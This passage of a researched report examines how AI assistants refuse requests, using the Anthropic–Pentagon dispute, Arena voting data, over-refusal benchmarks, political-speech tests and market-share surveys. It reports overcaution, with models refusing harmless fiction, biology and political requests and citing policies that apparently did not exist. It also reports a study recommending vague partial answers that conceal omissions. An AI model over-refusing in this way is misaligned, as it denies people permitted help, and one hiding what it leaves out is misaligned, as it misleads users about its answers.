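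Anthropic held to its position, and early in 2026 the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at about the same time. Many people sided with Anthropic, and Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. The publicity probably attracted many new users, most of whom would never have asked Claude to run a weapon. They may have been expressing approval of the company or dislike of the government more than a preference for an assistant that refuses requests.

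Anthropic also sued. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

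The dispute shows that a large customer may reject limits that ordinary users would never notice. It is weaker evidence about commercial buyers, who can't put a supplier on a government blacklist and can usually choose another supplier. A more permissive policy might not have removed the court's concern, because the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Any company that runs a closed model has some of that ability, however few requests the model refuses, so a buyer who wants to be free of the company's influence needs an open-weight model.

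## How users respond when an assistant refuses

What a provider loses by refusing lawful requests depends on how many people make them and what those people do next.

### How often people ask for restricted things

In the best-known study of what people ask ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a large sample of conversations from OpenAI's own records by topic. According to the United Nations University, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% concerned games or role-play. ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so 0.4% was about 10 million a day.

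Neither category measures the number of restricted requests. Most relationship advice is harmless, and a request for an erotic short story might fall under fiction instead of role-play.

Refusals give another rough measure of how often people ask about restricted subjects. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The models declined on ethical grounds in 2.7% of responses. That figure may overstate the share for a general assistant, because it includes mistaken refusals and because people who visit such a site may enjoy testing a model's limits. Restricted subjects therefore probably make up no more than a few percent of requests to a general assistant, though neither study set out to measure this.

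Software also sorts rare kinds of conversation badly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked a program that labeled some conversations as "expressing" rather than asking for something. Only about 35% of the conversations labeled "expressing" were labeled correctly.

Personal use appears much more common in surveys than in the logs. Gizmodo cites one survey in which about one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships, and another in which about half of adult users had sought "psychological support" from one. The logs count messages rather than people, so both kinds of figure can be right. If 10 of the 500 messages someone sends in a year are about a divorce, that is only 2% of them, but help with the divorce may be what that person values most about the assistant.

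Personal conversations also run longer than most. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about relationships and personal reflection averaged almost three turns, compared with about one for image requests. A clumsy rule about emotional subjects could therefore annoy many more people than one would expect from the 1.9% figure.

People who expect ChatGPT to refuse erotica may go straight to another service or give up on the idea, and logs can't record the requests they never make. Before AI Dungeon introduced its filter, 31% of the players' stories in a researcher's sample were sexually explicit. Those players had chosen a storytelling game, so they don't represent ordinary users, but the gap between 31% and 0.4% shows how much the share of sexual content depends on what a product allows and whom it attracts.

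### Voting against refusals

Pasch kept only the Arena conversations with a single request, which left 49,938 comparisons. He labeled 3,500 responses by hand and trained software to label the rest. The software was right 88% of the time on responses it had not seen. The table leaves out answers with a warning about the model's technical limits.

| Kind of response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
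|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

When voters compared two answers, they preferred an ethical refusal to an ordinary answer only 4% of the time, and a technical refusal 13% of the time. People seem to dislike being told that an assistant won't answer more than being told that it can't. Answers with an ethical warning did about as well as ordinary answers, which suggests that voters minded losing the answer much more than getting a short lecture with it. They were more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

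Arena votes probably overstate how much refusals bother people. A voter sees both responses side by side, so the other model's answer often shows that the refusal was unnecessary. Someone using a single assistant sees only the refusal. Arena voters also came to compare models, unlike most people who open ChatGPT, and they lose nothing by voting against a model.

### Partial answers

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether the wording of a refusal matters. They hired 480 Americans online, and each rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Participants read a request along with a motive to imagine. For example, they might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or want to rework the jokes into something offensive. Then they read a reply that the researchers had prepared in advance. It was one of five kinds:

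- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offered related information instead
- a partial answer, which gave general information but left out anything specific enough to act on
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best, even when imagining a malicious motive. Every kind of refusal lowered their ratings of the reply's helpfulness and their willingness to use the assistant again. Partial answers had less than half the effect of flat refusals, and the other two kinds fell in between. The imagined motive made little difference on its own. However, people playing a role may not react like people with a real need, and nobody in the experiment faced the consequences of a harmful answer.

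Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers that are deliberately vague and don't mention that anything is missing. Justice Stevens saw the same problem in library filters. Participants rated each reply immediately, before they could have discovered that it was no use. The more honest alternative, which declined openly and offered related information, got lower ratings.

The nine AI models that Zheng and colleagues tested rarely gave partial answers. One reason may be that reward models, the software that scores answers during training, often scored partial answers below the other kinds of refusal.

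### Whether people keep talking

In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking Claude for help with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused, even after he explained that it was fiction. He then entered the same prompts in a new conversation, and Claude went along with the story.

AI models generate text partly at random, so they can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, treats this as a natural experiment. He searched two public collections of conversations for near-identical requests that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Then he checked whether the person sent another message:

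effect of a refusal = share who continued after it − share who would have continued after an answer.

Nobody can observe the second share for people who were refused, so Kireyev estimates it from people who made similar requests and got an answer. The statistical model adjusts for the wording of the request and how risky it looked. The comparison fails if refusals also depended on something this adjustment missed.

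Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had enough data to analyze. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the person continued the conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The largest drop, 17 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drops for the November 2023 and January 2024 versions were 13 and 10 points.

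The same model's refusals could drive away more people in one group than in another. A refusal from GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points among general users but only 2.9 points in a sample weighted toward risky requests. Perhaps people who often make risky requests expect refusals and know how to get around them.

People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so comparing everyone who got a refusal with everyone who got an answer overstates the effect of refusing. For Koala-13b, an early open-weight model, the gap between the two groups is 21 points before Kireyev's adjustment and 3 points after it. Pasch made no such adjustment, so some of the penalty he found may also be due to the requests rather than the refusals.

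After GPT-3.5 Turbo refused requests in one set of conversations, 78% of users' non-empty messages repeated the refused request or pushed it further. So people who continue a conversation aren't necessarily satisfied with it.

Refusals probably cut short few conversations overall. If 3% of conversations began with a refusal, and each refusal made the person 10 percentage points less likely to continue, 3 more conversations in every 1,000 would end early. But the users Kireyev studied were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and he couldn't see whether anyone canceled a subscription. Repeated refusals might also drive away people who would tolerate one.

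Grush had not left Claude when he wrote his complaint. He was considering Gemini because it was better value, but remained undecided largely because Claude followed long conversations better. In a poll attached to his article, 36% of 168 voters called Claude too preachy and 39% reported no problems. The article's headline probably attracted people who were already annoyed. *5 Reasons Why Users Ditch Claude* (Adorno, 2026) lists lecturing alongside hidden watermarks in Claude's text, usage limits and weak tools for images and video.

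### Testing for over-refusal

Researchers test for over-refusal by writing harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many a model declines. XSTest, a widely used test from 2024, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A good test also includes requests that really are dangerous, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

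In studies from 2026, refusal rates range from almost zero to almost 100%. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) covers 29,140 evaluations of ten models on a range of subjects. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) uses existing medical and biological test questions. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) uses questions about laboratory procedures, and *RefusalBench* (2026) uses prompts about biological research, sorted by risk.

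| Requests | Model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | All ten models | 0.28% |
| Mixed subjects | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66% |
| Biomedical test questions (text) | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5 | 0–0.4% |
| Laboratory procedures | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 | 0% |
| Laboratory procedures | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.1% |
| Biological research, harmless prompts only | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |

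The 91.7% comes from only 12 prompts, which the researchers ran five times each. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 between two versions of Opus that refused almost none of the biomedical test questions, so the choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Someone studying for a medical exam and someone planning research on a virus could have opposite opinions of Anthropic's models.

A prompt's wording can affect refusals as much as its subject does. In *RefusalBench*, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all prompts, harmless or not, under the standard wording, and 86.7% of the same prompts under a different framing.

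Refusals can hide a model's ability, as with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. It often finished last of four models on biomedical questions, but it led when researchers counted only the questions it had answered. On a set of medical exam questions, 215 of its 258 misses were on questions that the other three models all got right.

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic was deliberately cautious at launch and expected to send some legitimate scientific and security requests to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Users whose requests are rerouted still get an answer, so Fable's low scores may overstate what its customers lost.

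By September, Anthropic expected 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions in the next version, Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic said the new safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a cheaper model that it said had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models.

Most researchers test models through the interface that companies provide for developers. Lipphardt et al. (2026) compared this interface with the web versions of major commercial models and found that the web versions were consistently more restrictive. Tests can therefore understate the restrictions that ordinary users encounter.

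### Criticism of restrictive governments

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of how models respond to political requests. The Board's researchers sent seven requests to ten models, in English and from Australia. The requests were about leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that mostly don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

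Two of the requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical poem. The table shows how often some of the models refused to write them.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten models | 14% | 34% |

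The stated reason for some refusals was a general policy against criticizing named leaders, although the same model had written a flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles. As far as the Oversight Board could tell, no such policies existed. If the Board is right, these were over-refusals under the companies' own rules.

The pattern doesn't prove that the models learned to obey foreign laws. Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, so models may also avoid inherently controversial subjects. In one refusal, Claude Opus 4 said a protest flyer could put people at risk, which is a more reasonable worry in Saudi Arabia than in Chile. Restrictive laws also made no clear difference to two other kinds of request. Whether or not a place had such laws, models declined 41% of requests for a yes-or-no opinion and more than 90% of requests involving violence.

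Refusal rates also don't measure how answers change when the assistant doesn't refuse. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate university study in which ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It said China generally isn't considered one when asked in English, but that it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese.

Hardly anyone asks an assistant for a protest flyer, so companies probably lose few customers by refusing to write one, even though the refusal may matter a lot to an exile organizing a demonstration in Brisbane.

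### Stricter and looser companies

If ordinary people strongly preferred strict or permissive assistants, that preference might appear in market shares. The best recent figures for American consumers come from *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,999 adults who use AI, weighted to resemble the country's AI users.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Its users on a paid plan |
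|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 32% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 18% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 28% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 34% |
| Grok | 20% | 1.8% | 21% |

xAI deliberately gave Grok looser rules. Grok had many visitors, but only about one in eleven made it their main assistant. Microsoft aimed to make Copilot a product that parents would trust, and its share was only slightly higher, at about one in nine. ChatGPT's share was two in three. Neither strictness nor looseness seems to be enough on its own to win the mass market.

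Distribution explains some of these numbers. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its other products, while Microsoft sells Copilot through employers. People had bought only 28% of Copilot's paid plans for themselves, compared with 79% of ChatGPT's.

Some people choose an assistant for its capability. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, far above its 7% share overall. Its users were also the most likely to have a paid plan. Multiplying the first and last columns of the table suggests that about 12% of American AI users had a paid Claude plan, close to Gemini's 14%, although Gemini had more than twice as many users. Programmers have good reasons to pay for a tool that helps them at work, even if it refuses some requests for sexual content.

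Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. Some may have trusted Claude more for its caution. Seventy-six percent of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had only heard of it. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it. But people who distrust an assistant also tend to stop using it, which would produce the same gap.

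Businesses seem to favor Anthropic more than consumers do. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models in 2025, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. OpenAI still had more total revenue, reporting an annual rate of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, while Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026. These figures are old for a market growing this fast, and coding probably accounts for much of Anthropic's lead among businesses.

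It's also hard to rank companies by strictness, because the ranking would depend on the subject, the model and the month. Claude Sonnet 4 refused far more political requests than Gemini 3 Flash, but a later Gemini Flash refused 7.1% of requests about laboratory procedures, while Claude Opus 5 refused none.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, tried to separate the effects of strictness and answer quality. Using votes from the same Arena, they modeled which requests people make and which model they prefer, given that it might refuse. Closed models had larger shares because their answers were better, even though they refused more often. Those refusals left room for weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. If every model had to follow the same rules, closed models could gain still more of the market. But the Arena is free and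 shows models side by side, so the estimates leave out much of the effect of price and distribution.

In an experiment in Zou's survey, people chose between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy terms. Their choices implied that keeping human reviewers out of their conversations was worth $11.20 a month to them. The plans did not differ in what the assistant would refuse, but adding that would be simple and could put a price on refusals in the same way.

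The companies' own rule changes are harder to learn from. When Anthropic loosened its safeguards with Fable 5.1, it also improved the model's coding and made it 75% cheaper to reuse information the model had already processed. If customers came back that month, even Anthropic might have had trouble working out why.
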